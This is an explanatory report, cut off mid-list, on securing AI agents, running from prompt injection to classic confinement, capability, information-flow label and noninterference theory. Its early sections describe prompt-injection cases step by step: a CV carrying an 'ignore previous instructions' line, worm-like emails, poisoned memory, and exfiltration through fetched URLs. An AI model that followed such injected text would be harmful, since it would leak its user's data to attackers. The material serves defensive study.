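# Information-flow labels, capabilities, sandboxes and encryption in AI systems, and why secure components do not guarantee a secure system

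## How an AI agent can be attacked, and what securing a part or the whole means

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model then outputs text. If the text is a tool call, the program carries out the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the task is complete.

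Engineers protect agents with four mechanisms that are older than language models: labels on data, capabilities, sandboxes and encryption. Each guards one part of a system, or one boundary between parts. Guarding each part well does not settle whether the whole system is secure, a question security researchers were already raising in the 1970s.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Everything the agent works with must go into that sequence. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes this arrangement in agents that resemble OpenClaw, an assistant that works directly in its user's computing environment and accepts third-party add-ons. In these agents, the user's instruction, the earlier conversation, the contents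 of opened files and the text of any loaded add-on share one buffer, the context window.

Older systems had the same weakness, and engineers removed it by separating commands from data. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, describes how a new signalling standard moved the commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers now prevent it with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so the database engine cannot interpret the user's input as part of it.

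Language models have no such fix. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a model does not distinguish between data and instructions, because internally it only ever predicts the next token. Developers can put markers around a web page to show that it is data, but the markers are tokens in the same stream, and nothing outside the model forces it to follow them.

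### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the model follows as if they came from its user. The term dates from 2022. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant adds hidden text asking the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. If the model complies, it has treated part of the CV as a command.

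At first, most people who tried prompt injection typed the hostile prompts into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an attacker without access to the chatbot can instead place text where an application will retrieve it. They built a test assistant on OpenAI's models and gave it tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. All the tools returned prepared content, so no real account was at risk. In one demonstration, a hostile email made the assistant read the address book and forward the same email to the contacts in it, which is how a computer worm spreads. In another, the assistant saved part of the injection in its notes. After a reset, it behaved normally until the user asked it to read those notes, and then the injection took effect again.

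Greshake and colleagues also tested the attack on real products. They steered Microsoft's Bing Chat with prompts placed in the hidden comments of a web page, including prompts that the service blocked when a user typed them in. The results were weaker against the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot, where the injections lost much of their effect inside larger programs. These tests showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it succeeded.

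Whether better models will end prompt injection is an open question. David C thinks it may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past a separation that the model itself has to maintain. Its evidence is that attackers have repeatedly defeated model-based defences for both image classifiers and language models. This is not proof, and the paper grants that defences inside the model can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks.

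Obeying only the user, even perfectly, would not make an agent secure either. Agents often have to follow instructions in what they read, such as the documentation for a service they are learning to use. A false payment address in an email can also end up in a tool call even if the email contains no instructions. Microsoft's developer guide *Information-flow control* therefore offers the pessimistic rule of thumb that anything an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do because of a model's mistake or an attacker's injection.

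### An assistant that reads email

An example adapted from Dongol (2026), *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, shows the danger. Alice has an assistant that can read her incoming email, look up her private account number, send messages and fetch web pages. She asks it to summarise a new email, which doesn't require anything to leave her account.

1. The attacker has sent Alice that email. One line in it asks the reader to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with Alice's account number added to the end of the web address.
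2. The assistant looks up the account number and opens the email. Both are now in the model's context window.
3. The model follows the line in the email and produces a call to the fetch tool, with the number in the address.
4. The program carries out the call. The attacker's server receives a request for that address and so learns the number, whatever page it sends back.

The attacker did not break into anything. A request to fetch a page sends information out, even though it looks like a way of bringing information in. An injected call to send a message would also have sent information out, but more openly.

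Attacks on real products have used the same route. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven, including one on ChatGPT's Mac app. In that attack, a hostile document or website planted instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app loaded invisible images from the attacker's server, sending a piece of the user's conversations in each image's web address. In all eleven attacks, according to the paper, information flowed where it should not have.

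### The terms security engineers use

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sorts security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. Confidentiality is protection against the first, and integrity is protection against the second. For agents, integrity also means that a stranger's text should not determine what Alice's assistant does. In the example, integrity fails first, when the email changes the assistant's behaviour, and that failure leads to the loss of confidentiality.

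A principal is a person, program or agent on whose authority an action takes place. Alice and the attacker are both principals, but the attacker has authority only to send Alice mail. The harmful fetch runs on Alice's authority even though the attacker chose it, so a check based only on whose assistant made the request will approve it.

Data or authority crosses a trust boundary when it passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The term does not appear in the first edition of Howard and LeBlanc's handbook *Writing Secure Code* (2002), but the second edition (2003) defines it, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog. Alice's assistant has trust boundaries at the inbox, where strangers' text comes in, and at the fetch tool, where data goes out. There is no trust boundary inside the context window, which holds both the account number and the attacker's sentence.

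The component that guards a boundary is a reference monitor, an idea set out by Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that some of them would write programs to attack it. The study's answer was a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data or a program with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

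- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system always invokes it;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

The last of these ruled out GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time, which had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, including its supporting software.

For Alice's assistant, the reference monitor would be a small program between the model and the tools that checks each call against a written policy before the call runs. The model cannot do this job because a well-chosen sentence can change its behaviour, which amounts to tampering, and because nobody can test it completely. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and applies the same reasoning to a second model used to watch the first. However, the monitor can only enforce the written policy, which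 may not match what Alice wanted.

Least privilege is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. Summarising an email does not require fetching web pages, so the assistant should not be able to fetch them during that job. This would stop the attack at step 3. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's needs change between requests: Alice may ask her assistant to summarise an email and, a minute later, to send her account number to her bank. David C repeats a simple version of the rule from an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under that version, when the assistant opened a stranger's email, it would lose access to the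 account number and to its outgoing tools. That would protect it from this attack, but it would also be unable to write a reply.

### Four mechanisms, each with its own part to protect

An information-flow label is a tag on data that records who may read it and how trustworthy its source is. In the example, labels would mark the account number as readable only by Alice and the email as untrusted. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. Capabilities would protect the lookup, sending and fetching tools from any program without the matching capability. A sandbox is an execution environment that limits the files, network connections and system functions a program can reach, and it would protect the rest of Alice's computer from the assistant. Encryption makes data unreadable without the key, and it would protect her mail and account number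 from outsiders while they are stored or sent over a network.

From here on, this report uses "capability" only in its computer security sense of a granted right, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in their glossary as an unforgeable ticket. Writers on AI usually use a model's "capabilities" to mean what it can do.

### The part and the whole

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US standards institute NIST, defines a system as an arrangement of parts that together show a behaviour or meaning the individual parts do not. A system's properties, including its security, come from both the parts and their interactions. Component-level security is what an engineer can check on one part, such as a model, tool, sandbox or connection, while system-level security concerns everything the connected parts can do together.

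Suppose an engineer tests each part of Alice's assistant separately. The mail tool delivers messages exactly as they arrived. The lookup tool gives out the account number only for requests made on Alice's authority. The fetch tool retrieves public pages over an encrypted connection and cannot open her files. Every part passes, and every part behaved the same way during the attack. Alice wants to be sure that, whatever email arrives, no series of actions by the connected parts can send her account number to someone she has not approved, and that is a property of the whole system rather than of any one part.

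Adding the four mechanisms does not by itself provide that property. Encryption protects the fetch request on its way to the attacker's server, where the attacker reads it. A sandbox that permits web access also permits this request. If the assistant holds one capability for the lookup and another for fetching pages, both actions are authorized. Labels come closest because they are meant to control where data goes, but they help only if the number keeps its label as it passes through the model and the system checks that label everywhere data can leave.

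The failure can also happen without an attacker. In a case that Microsoft describes, an employee named Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who wants the figures but is not authorized to see them. The agent is allowed to read and answer both messages, but its reply to Marco can reveal the figures.

A system with several agents has more connections to consider. Suppose Alice replaces her assistant with two, one that reads mail and another that holds the account number and can fetch pages. Neither can carry out the attack alone, but the first can pass the attacker's sentence to the second. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on systems of this kind, describe attacks in which hostile content travels through honest agents to a privileged tool. They treat each separately addressable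 agent as a principal. They also warn against blaming every failure in such a system on the interaction between agents, and propose removing the connection to see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. An injection that works just as well on one agent alone is an ordinary component failure.

For agents in general, it is not even settled which property to check. Alice's account number is an easy case, because we can state in one sentence what must not happen. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) argues that no adequate definition yet states when an agent's actions faithfully reflect what its user intended, and that existing defences cover parts of the problem but do not guarantee the whole, even when combined. Saltzer and Schroeder identified a more basic difficulty. A secure system must prevent all unauthorised use, so proving it secure means showing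 that its designers anticipated every possible threat. They warned that designers who focus only on protection mechanisms, especially ones that no attack could break even in principle, can come to trust the whole system too much.

Current agents give some reason for the same worry. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Kireev, Holz and Rieck (2026) tested four widely used agents similar to OpenClaw and found that several of the protection mechanisms failed even against attackers with modest means. They also found that well-established operating-system techniques would address many of the weaknesses, but that running these agents securely took detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

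## 1966 to 1997: capabilities, sandboxes and labels for ordinary programs

Most of those operating-system techniques go back to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s and 1970s. These machines ran programs for many people at once, so their designers had to keep one person's mistake or malice from harming the others. Lampson writes in *Protection* (1971) that designers had more recently realised that programs need the same protection from one another as users do.

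### Capabilities and the access matrix

The word "capability" entered computing in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*, a history of machines built on the idea. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in their design for a supervisor, the core program that runs a shared computer. In this design, each computation has its own list of capabilities, or C-list. Each entry points to one object, such as a memory segment or an input device, and specifies what the computation may do with it. For a segment, that could be reading, writing, executing or a combination of these.

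A program refers to an object by the position of its entry in the list. Entry 5, for instance, might be a salary file that the program may read. The program can get new entries only through the supervisor, for example by creating an object, looking in a directory it can already reach, or receiving an entry from another program. Only the supervisor can write in the list, so no program can forge a capability.

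A program can also delegate, which means passing on some of its rights. Dennis and Van Horn worked out the steps for a programmer who wants to test code that may well be faulty:

1. The testing program asks the supervisor for a second, empty C-list.
2. It copies chosen entries into that list and can weaken them on the way, for instance by granting the right to execute a segment but not to read it. It cannot grant anything it does not hold itself.
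3. It starts the untested code, which can use only the second list.
4. If the code tries to use something outside its list, or to write to a segment it may only read, the supervisor suspends it and alerts the testing program.

The untested code can therefore damage only what the tester has lent it.

Lampson put capabilities and their main rival into a single picture, the access matrix. Each row stands for a domain, meaning a context in which a running program has certain rights, and each column stands for an object. The cell where they meet lists what that domain may do to that object. This is part of his example, with a plus sign for any right that the holder may copy to other domains:

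| | File 1 | File 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | owner+, read+, write+ | none |
| Domain 2 | read+ | write |
| Domain 3 | read | owner+ |

Domain 1 owns File 1 and has let the other two domains read it. Domain 2 can pass that right on because its right carries a copy flag, which Domain 3's lacks. Lampson explains that without the flag, nobody could stop a subordinate program that still has bugs from giving access away.

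Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so no system stores the whole matrix. Storing it by rows gives each domain a list of the objects it can reach, and each entry in that list is a capability. Storing it by columns gives each object a list of who can reach it, called an access-control list. Both hold the same information, but the system checks access differently with each. With an access-control list, a program names a file, and the system checks whether the program or its user is on the file's list. With a capability, the program presents a reference that both identifies the file and grants permission to use it.

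Revoking access is easier with access-control lists, because the owner can delete an entry from one list. Capabilities are scattered over many lists, and some are copies of copies. Dennis and Van Horn let a computation erase entries from a C-list it had set up for a subordinate, and let an owner delete an object, after which every capability for it fails. Neither operation lets an owner revoke just one capability given to an independent program. Lampson called it an unresolved issue whether owners should be able to revoke access at all, although most systems allowed it. A common solution is to give the other program a capability for a small forwarding program instead of one for the object itself, and to shut the forwarder down when access should end.

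Delegation also makes it hard to predict who will end up with access. Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) cites a result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that, for access-matrix systems in general, it may be undecidable whether a right will ever leak to a given process. This means that no procedure can answer the question for every such system. Denning considered the result mainly of theoretical interest, but it led her to look for restrictions that would make a system's security easy to decide.

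### The confused deputy

Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident that showed the practical difference between names and capabilities. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running it could name a file to receive debugging output.
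2. The staff wanted statistics on which language features people used. They made the compiler write these to a file called STAT in SYSX, and gave it a licence to write to any file in its own directory.
3. The same directory contained BILL, the company's billing information.
4. A user who had learned that name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system found that the compiler had a valid licence and let it write over the billing information.

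The compiler ran with two sets of rights, the user's and its own, and its request to open a file did not specify which set applied. It used its own rights for a job that should have depended on the user's. A program that acts for someone else and mixes up rights in this way is called a confused deputy.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and that name did not exist when the programmers wrote that part of the compiler. It could refuse to write to BILL, but then someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file.

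Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and other things besides files had access rules. At one point the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. The compiler would write the statistics through its own capability and the debugging output through the user's, without handling any file names. A user without a capability for BILL could not supply one, so step 4 could not happen. Dennis and Van Horn's design already supported this with a call that starts a protected program with its own C-list and adds one capability chosen by the caller. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe a way to get the same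 result on Unix, in which a launcher with few rights opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler.

Hardy concludes that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, because adding them to older mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. He was senior architect at Key Logic, which developed the capability-based system KeyKOS. He also reports that his capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, but he gives no measurements. His argument about the billing file does not depend on such measurements.

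Capabilities protect an object from every program that has no reference to it. This protection depends on the supervisor to prevent forgery and on whoever hands out capabilities to choose sensibly. Capabilities do not limit what a holder uses a right for. If the compiler had needed its own capability for BILL, perhaps to record charges, a bug could still have sent the debugging output there.

Capabilities for an object also do not control copies of its data. In the matrix above, Domain 3 may read File 1 but may not pass that right on. But it owns File 2, and an owner can grant any right to its own file. Domain 3 can give itself permission to write to File 2, copy the contents of File 1 into it, and then let a fourth domain read File 2. The rules allow every step, and revoking Domain 3's access to File 1 afterwards does not affect the copy.

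The same is true of access-control lists. Myers and Liskov (1997), in *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control*, write that both mechanisms help prevent the release of information but do not control where it goes after release. An owner would have to trust every program the data might reach, which is impossible in a large system that includes outside code.

### Sandboxes and the confinement problem

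The danger is greatest when someone runs a stranger's program on private data. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) calls the program the "service" and the person running it the "customer". Designers already knew how to run a service in a controlled environment, later called a sandbox, where it could reach only the data the customer had granted it.

Two risks remained. A service might do its job badly, but then the customer would have the wrong results as evidence. It might also pass the customer's input to the service's owner, usually without any sign that it had done so. The problem of preventing this leak is called the confinement problem.

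Lampson lists every route he could think of. A service with memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write to a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears, or simply send a message. Other routes are less obvious:

- **The bill.** The owner gets a copy of the customer's bill, so the service can encode data in it. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting to zero takes more far-reaching measures.
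- **File locks.** Some systems do not let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service can open and close a file that it may only read, while a program outside tries to open the same file for writing. Success or failure gives that program one bit. With two more files as clocks, one to signal that a bit is ready and one to confirm its arrival, the pair can send a whole stream.
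- **The load on the machine.** The service can vary how much it computes and how much it uses the disk, and another program can measure the effect on the computer's performance. This channel is noisy and may be very slow. However, a suitable code will get the data through no matter how small the effect is, provided it is not zero.

Lampson calls files and locks "storage channels" and the bill a "legitimate channel". He reserves "covert channel" for something that nobody intended to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Later writers often extend the term to hidden storage channels such as the file lock.

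One sufficient rule is total isolation, under which a confined program keeps nothing from one call to the next and calls no other program. Lampson considers this impractical because it rules out even ordinary requests to the supervisor, such as opening a file. He instead lets a confined program call any program that the customer trusts or that the system also confines. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

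For the bill and the load, he proposes masking, in which the customer decides what goes into these channels. The customer can work out the bill from published prices, much as companies do with purchase orders, and the service can reject the job. The supervisor has to make the service's load match the customer's specification, slowing it down or adding unneeded disk operations if necessary. This may be inefficient, so some customers might accept a limit on the rate of leakage instead.

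These measures work only if the designers have found every channel. Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to do that in a system of even moderate complexity, and he offered his own list as a plausibility argument.

A sandbox protects what is outside it, and one that confines its program also protects the data inside. This protection depends on the supervisor and on every trusted program that the confined code can call. A sandbox controls which routes are open but not what information is sent along them, so a bill that the program is allowed to send can still contain a secret. Closing more routes also makes programs less useful. In *Mostly-static decentralized information flow control*, Myers found both problems in Java, which ran applets, small programs downloaded from websites. Java's security mechanisms blocked many useful applications, yet hostile applets could still leak private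 information.

### Labels for secrecy and integrity

Under total confinement, a service cannot keep anything it learned during a job. Denning argues that if the system tracks which data is confidential and controls its flow, the service can keep the non-confidential part.

The armed forces already put labels on documents, and much of the early work on computer labels was for them. In the Bell-LaPadula model, developed at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force, subjects are programs acting for users, and objects are things such as files and printers. Each has a security level, which consists of a classification, such as secret, and a set of categories, such as the projects it concerns. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and it includes all of the other's categories. The model has two main rules:

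- **No reading up:** a subject may read an object only if the subject's level dominates the object's level.
- **No writing down:** a subject may not read an object at one level and write what it has learned to an object at a lower level. This is the *-property, pronounced "star property".

The ban on writing to a lower classification level guards against untrustworthy programs. An officer with top-secret clearance might run a borrowed program that secretly copies a top-secret file into an unclassified one. Checking each access separately would not stop the copy, because the officer is allowed to open both files.

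Bell (1974), in *Secure Computer Systems*, simplified the check by giving each subject a current level. A subject may read objects at or below this level and append to objects at or above it without reading them. It may both read and write an object only if the object is at its current level. Bell also allowed trusted subjects to ignore the *-property, provided someone had demonstrated that they would not cause the leaks it was meant to prevent. Without such exceptions, information could never move to a lower level.

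The details were easy to get wrong. Denning concluded from the published description of ADEPT-50, a labelled time-sharing system, that a process with top-secret clearance could write to an existing unclassified file regardless of what it had read.

Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules also let an unclassified program overwrite a top-secret file, since the information moves upwards. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (Biba, 1977), another MITRE report for the Air Force, addresses this kind of damage. Biba considers a subsystem to have integrity if others can trust it to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, even a bad one. He assumes someone has already checked that the subsystem works properly, and asks how to stop other programs from corrupting it.

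Biba distinguishes direct attacks, such as writing over another program's data, from indirect ones, such as supplying a malicious routine for the other program to run. He compares the first to attacking someone with a knife and the second to poisoning their food. Guarding against indirect attacks requires knowing where each piece of data originally came from and how it got there.

Biba's best-known policy, strict integrity, reverses the secrecy rules. A subject may not read data of lower integrity than its own or write to objects of higher integrity. Under his low-water-mark policy, a subject may read low-integrity data, but its integrity level then falls to match. David C repeats a similar rule for language models, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever supplied the text.

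The secrecy and integrity models differ mathematically only in the direction in which information flows, so Ray (2018) calls them fundamentally equivalent in a lecture. *Access Control*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University, points out that they differ in practice because a program can produce bad data without reading anything bad, but cannot leak a secret without reading it. Protecting integrity therefore requires some trust in the program itself.

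### Denning's lattice

Denning gave these schemes a common mathematical form. Her model has a finite set of security classes, which serve as the labels, and a relation → between them. A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. Information flows from one class to another whenever data in the first affects the value of data in the second.

She argued that any consistent set of flow rules forms a lattice. Data may always stay in its own class. If A → B and B → C, then A → C must hold, because a program could move data from A to B and then from B to C. Any two classes A and B also have a least upper bound, or join, written A ⊕ B. This is the least restrictive class that both may flow into.

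The join determines the label of derived data. If a program computes a result from several inputs, the label of the result is the join of all their labels:

label of f(a₁, …, aₙ) = label of a₁ ⊕ … ⊕ label of aₙ

The program may store the result in b only if this label may flow to b's label. A less restrictive label would be unsafe, because a result can reveal any of its inputs. For example, computing c := a + b when b is 0 copies a into c.

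Labels can have several parts, each with its own lattice. To protect Alice's account number, a label could combine a set of readers with a trust level. Suppose the possible readers are Alice, her bank and a stranger, and data is either trusted or untrusted. There are eight possible sets of readers and two trust levels, which makes sixteen labels. Data may move to a label with the same readers or fewer, and with the same trust or less. With R for a set of readers and t for a trust level, where untrusted is below trusted, the rules are:

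(R₁, t₁) → (R₂, t₂) if R₂ ⊆ R₁ and t₂ ≤ t₁

(R₁, t₁) ⊕ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

| Data | Readers | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's account number | Alice, bank | trusted |
| The bank's published fees | Alice, bank, stranger | trusted |
| An email from the stranger | Alice, stranger | untrusted |
| Text derived from the number and the fees | Alice, bank | trusted |
| Text derived from the number and the email | Alice | untrusted |

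In the last row, Alice is the only reader because she is the only one allowed to read both sources, and the label is untrusted because the email is untrusted. This label is the least upper bound. Both sources could also flow to an untrusted label with no readers, but that would be stricter than necessary. A program that combines the account number with the email cannot send the result to the stranger or even the bank. It also cannot use the result to choose where a payment goes if the policy requires trusted data for that choice.

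### Explicit and implicit flows

An assignment such as b := a copies information directly, which Denning calls an explicit flow. Information can also move without any copying, as in this two-line program:

```
b := 1
if a = 0 then b := 0
```

At the end, b is 0 if a was 0 and 1 otherwise, so anyone who can read b learns whether a was 0. This is an implicit flow, because the information passes through the condition that decides whether an assignment runs. It occurs even when the second assignment does not run, because b is then still 1, which shows that a was not 0.

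A system that updates labels only when an assignment runs will miss some of these flows. Denning demonstrates this with a program by Fenton, who had designed an abstract computer with a label on every storage location:

```
b := c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
```

Suppose a is secret, while b and c start with the lowest label. If a is false, the second line sets c to true and gives it a's label. The third line does nothing, so b stays false. If a is true, the second line does nothing and c keeps its low label. The third line sets b to true, and b keeps its low label too. In both cases b equals a, with a label that lets anyone read it.

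Denning's solution is to have a compiler analyse the program before it runs, because a compiler can examine every branch, including those a particular run will skip. The compiler checks that information with each condition's label is allowed to flow to every variable assigned in the branches. If labels can change while the program runs, the compiler adds instructions that raise c's label whether or not the assignment to c happens.

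Checking a program before it runs also prevents a leak through the checks themselves. If the system instead blocks and logs forbidden operations during a run, a hostile program with access to a secret number can attempt that many forbidden operations, and its owner can learn the number by counting them in the log.

The analysis relies on the programmer to declare labels, and it can miss flows caused by faults in the hardware or the programming language, because those flows do not appear in the program. Denning excludes covert channels such as the load on the machine, and Myers and Liskov exclude timing channels. Device labels must also be accurate. If several people can read a printer's output, its label must include all of them.

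### Declassification, endorsement and labels with owners

Joins can only make labels stricter. If a program keeps combining data, its results may become so restricted that nobody can read them or act on them. Practical systems therefore need exceptions. Declassification loosens a secrecy label, for example so that a hospital can publish an average computed from private records. Endorsement raises a trust label. A program might mark a payment address in an email as trusted if it is on a list that Alice has approved. Someone has to judge that either change is safe, because the lattice provides no test for it.

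In earlier label systems, a central authority decided what to declassify. Myers and Liskov let the owners of the data decide. Their labels list each owner along with the readers that owner allows. Under the label {o1: r1, r2; o2: r2, r3}, only r2 may read the data, because r2 is the only reader both owners allow.

When a program combines data, the result keeps the policies of all the owners. If both source labels contain a policy from the same owner, the result allows that owner's data to go only to readers listed in both policies. Code running with an owner's authority can add readers to that owner's policy or remove it, but cannot change other owners' policies.

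Myers and Liskov show how this works in a medical study:

1. A patient's record starts with a label that lets only the patient and the hospital read it.
2. A data extractor, acting with the patient's authority, produces a version without names or other identifying details. It replaces the patient's policy with one owned by the researchers.
3. The researchers want to use a statistics package from another source, so they add it as a reader. The package can compute with the data but cannot release it, because it is not an owner.
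4. The package combines the data with its own private database. The result carries the researchers' policy and the package's policy, and only the package can read it.
5. The package removes its own policy, which lets the researchers read the result. They later remove theirs and publish.

The package's makers never have to show the researchers their database, and the researchers don't have to trust the package not to leak the patients' data. However, the patients must trust the extractor to remove their names, and publication is safe only if the study includes enough patients to hide each individual. This design lets anyone reviewing the system for leaks concentrate on the few places where code loosens a label.

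Small deliberate releases can add up to a larger leak. In another of Myers and Liskov's examples, a program compares a guess with a secret list of passwords and declassifies only the answer, yes or no. The programmer has decided that each answer reveals an acceptably small amount, but the label rules do not limit how many answers a caller can collect, so someone who tries every possible password will eventually find the right one.

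Labels thus protect data as it moves between programs, as long as the platform tracks them correctly and the code authorized to loosen them behaves well. But in a later article, *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model*, Myers and Liskov acknowledge that information-flow control had been difficult to put into practice.

### Why labels do not prevent destruction

Labels restrict where information goes, but a program can destroy data without leaking any. In Denning's model, constants such as 0 can belong to the lowest class, which may flow into every other class. A program that writes zeros over the only copy of Alice's tax records therefore follows the rules. The Tymshare compiler would also follow them when it wrote the user's debugging output over the billing information, if the billing information had the higher secrecy label, because information may flow upward.

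Integrity labels would prevent some of this damage. If BILL accepted only trusted data, the system would reject an untrusted user's output. However, a trusted program with trusted inputs could still delete the wrong file because of a bug. Capabilities or access-control lists can prevent that by withholding the right to delete from programs that do not need it. Denning deliberately left some such rights out of her model, including the right to execute code, and concluded that a practical system needs both access control and flow control.

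## 1982 to 2002: proofs that secure parts can make an insecure whole

Connecting components can make a system leak even when every component has working access control and flow control, and the smallest example uses two programs and two bits.

Let s be a secret bit, such as whether Alice has applied for a loan. A coin program tosses a fair coin and publishes the result, r. A masking program publishes r XOR s, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ.

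| Secret s | Coin r | Coin program publishes | Masking program publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The coin program never handles s, so its output, r, reveals nothing about s. The masking program's output, r XOR s, also reveals nothing on its own, because it is 0 half the time and 1 half the time whatever s is. But anyone who sees both outputs can compute s, because r XOR (r XOR s) = s.

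The masking program is a one-time pad, a perfect cipher as long as its key stays secret. The key here is r, which the coin program publishes. If the masking program had tossed its own coin, the two outputs together would be harmless.

### Noninterference

Researchers needed an exact definition of "reveals nothing" before they could prove anything about such combinations. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) supplied one. A group of users G does not interfere with another group G′ if nothing G does affects what G′ can see.

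Their model is a machine with a set of states and a fixed starting state. Users give it commands, each of which may change the state, and an output function determines what each user sees in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands, with a record of who gave each one. Let view(w, u) be what user u sees after w, and let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands from G. Then G does not interfere with G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′:

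view(w, u) = view(purge(w), u)

Suppose Alice saves a secret file and a stranger then asks how much disk space is free. Purging Alice's command leaves only the stranger's question. If the machine reports 90 gigabytes with her command and 91 without it, Alice interferes with the stranger, even though the stranger never opened her file. The definition also covers Lampson's file lock, provided the model includes a failed attempt to open a file among the things the user sees.

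A security policy is a set of such statements. For military levels, the policy is that users at or above any given level must not interfere with users below it. Another policy might let two groups communicate only through one set of commands, such as those of a program that reviews documents before release. Denning's lattice makes permitted flows transitive, but Goguen and Meseguer did not assume transitivity.

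They also said that the definition does not address users inferring unauthorized information from information they are authorized to have, which they call the aggregation problem. For example, a policy that lets a stranger read both r and r XOR s also lets the stranger compute s. The model also assumes that the output function includes everything the system reveals to its users.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

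Goguen and Meseguer's machines are deterministic, meaning that their inputs determine their outputs. Many real systems are not, for example because they run several processes at once in an order that varies. In 1986, Sutherland proposed a broader property, deducibility security, which requires that whatever a public observer sees is compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs. On its own, the masking program satisfies this property because an output of 0 could come from either value of s.

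Daryl McCullough found in the late 1980s that properties of this kind can disappear when systems are connected, and discussed the problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988). *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, illustrates the problem with two systems.

System A receives and sends secret messages and counts all of them. At a time it selects, it sends a public "stop" signal and then publicly reports whether its count was odd or even. System B works the same way, except that it receives the stop signal instead of sending it.

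Each system is deducibility secure. If A reports "odd", an observer cannot tell whether any secret messages came in, because A may have sent any number of its own. The same is true of B.

When the two systems are connected, each system's secret outputs go to the other, and A's stop signal goes to B. A message between them adds one to both counts, while a message from outside adds one only to the receiving system's count.

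| Messages between A and B | Secret messages from outside to A | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | even | even |
| 3 | 0 | odd | odd |
| 2 | 1 | odd | even |
| 3 | 1 | even | odd |

Without outside messages, the two reports always agree. If they differ, the observer knows that at least one secret message has come in.

This works the same way as the XOR example. Let n be the number of messages between the systems, and let a and b be the numbers of outside messages to A and to B. A reports whether n + a is odd, and B reports whether n + b is odd. In each report, n hides the secret, just as r did. But both reports use the same n, so comparing them cancels it and reveals whether a + b is odd.

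Brackin and colleagues trace the failure to what happens when a secret input comes immediately before a public one. A can always send one more secret message before it stops, to make its count odd or even as needed. B does not control the stop signal, so if a secret message reaches B just before the signal, B has no time to send another, and its report changes.

### Restrictiveness

McCullough proposed a stronger property, restrictiveness, that survives connection. It compares states of a component. Two states are equivalent, written σ₁ ≈ σ₂, if they differ only in secret information. Two sequences of events are equivalent if they contain the same public events in the same order. A component is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

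1. It accepts any input in any state.
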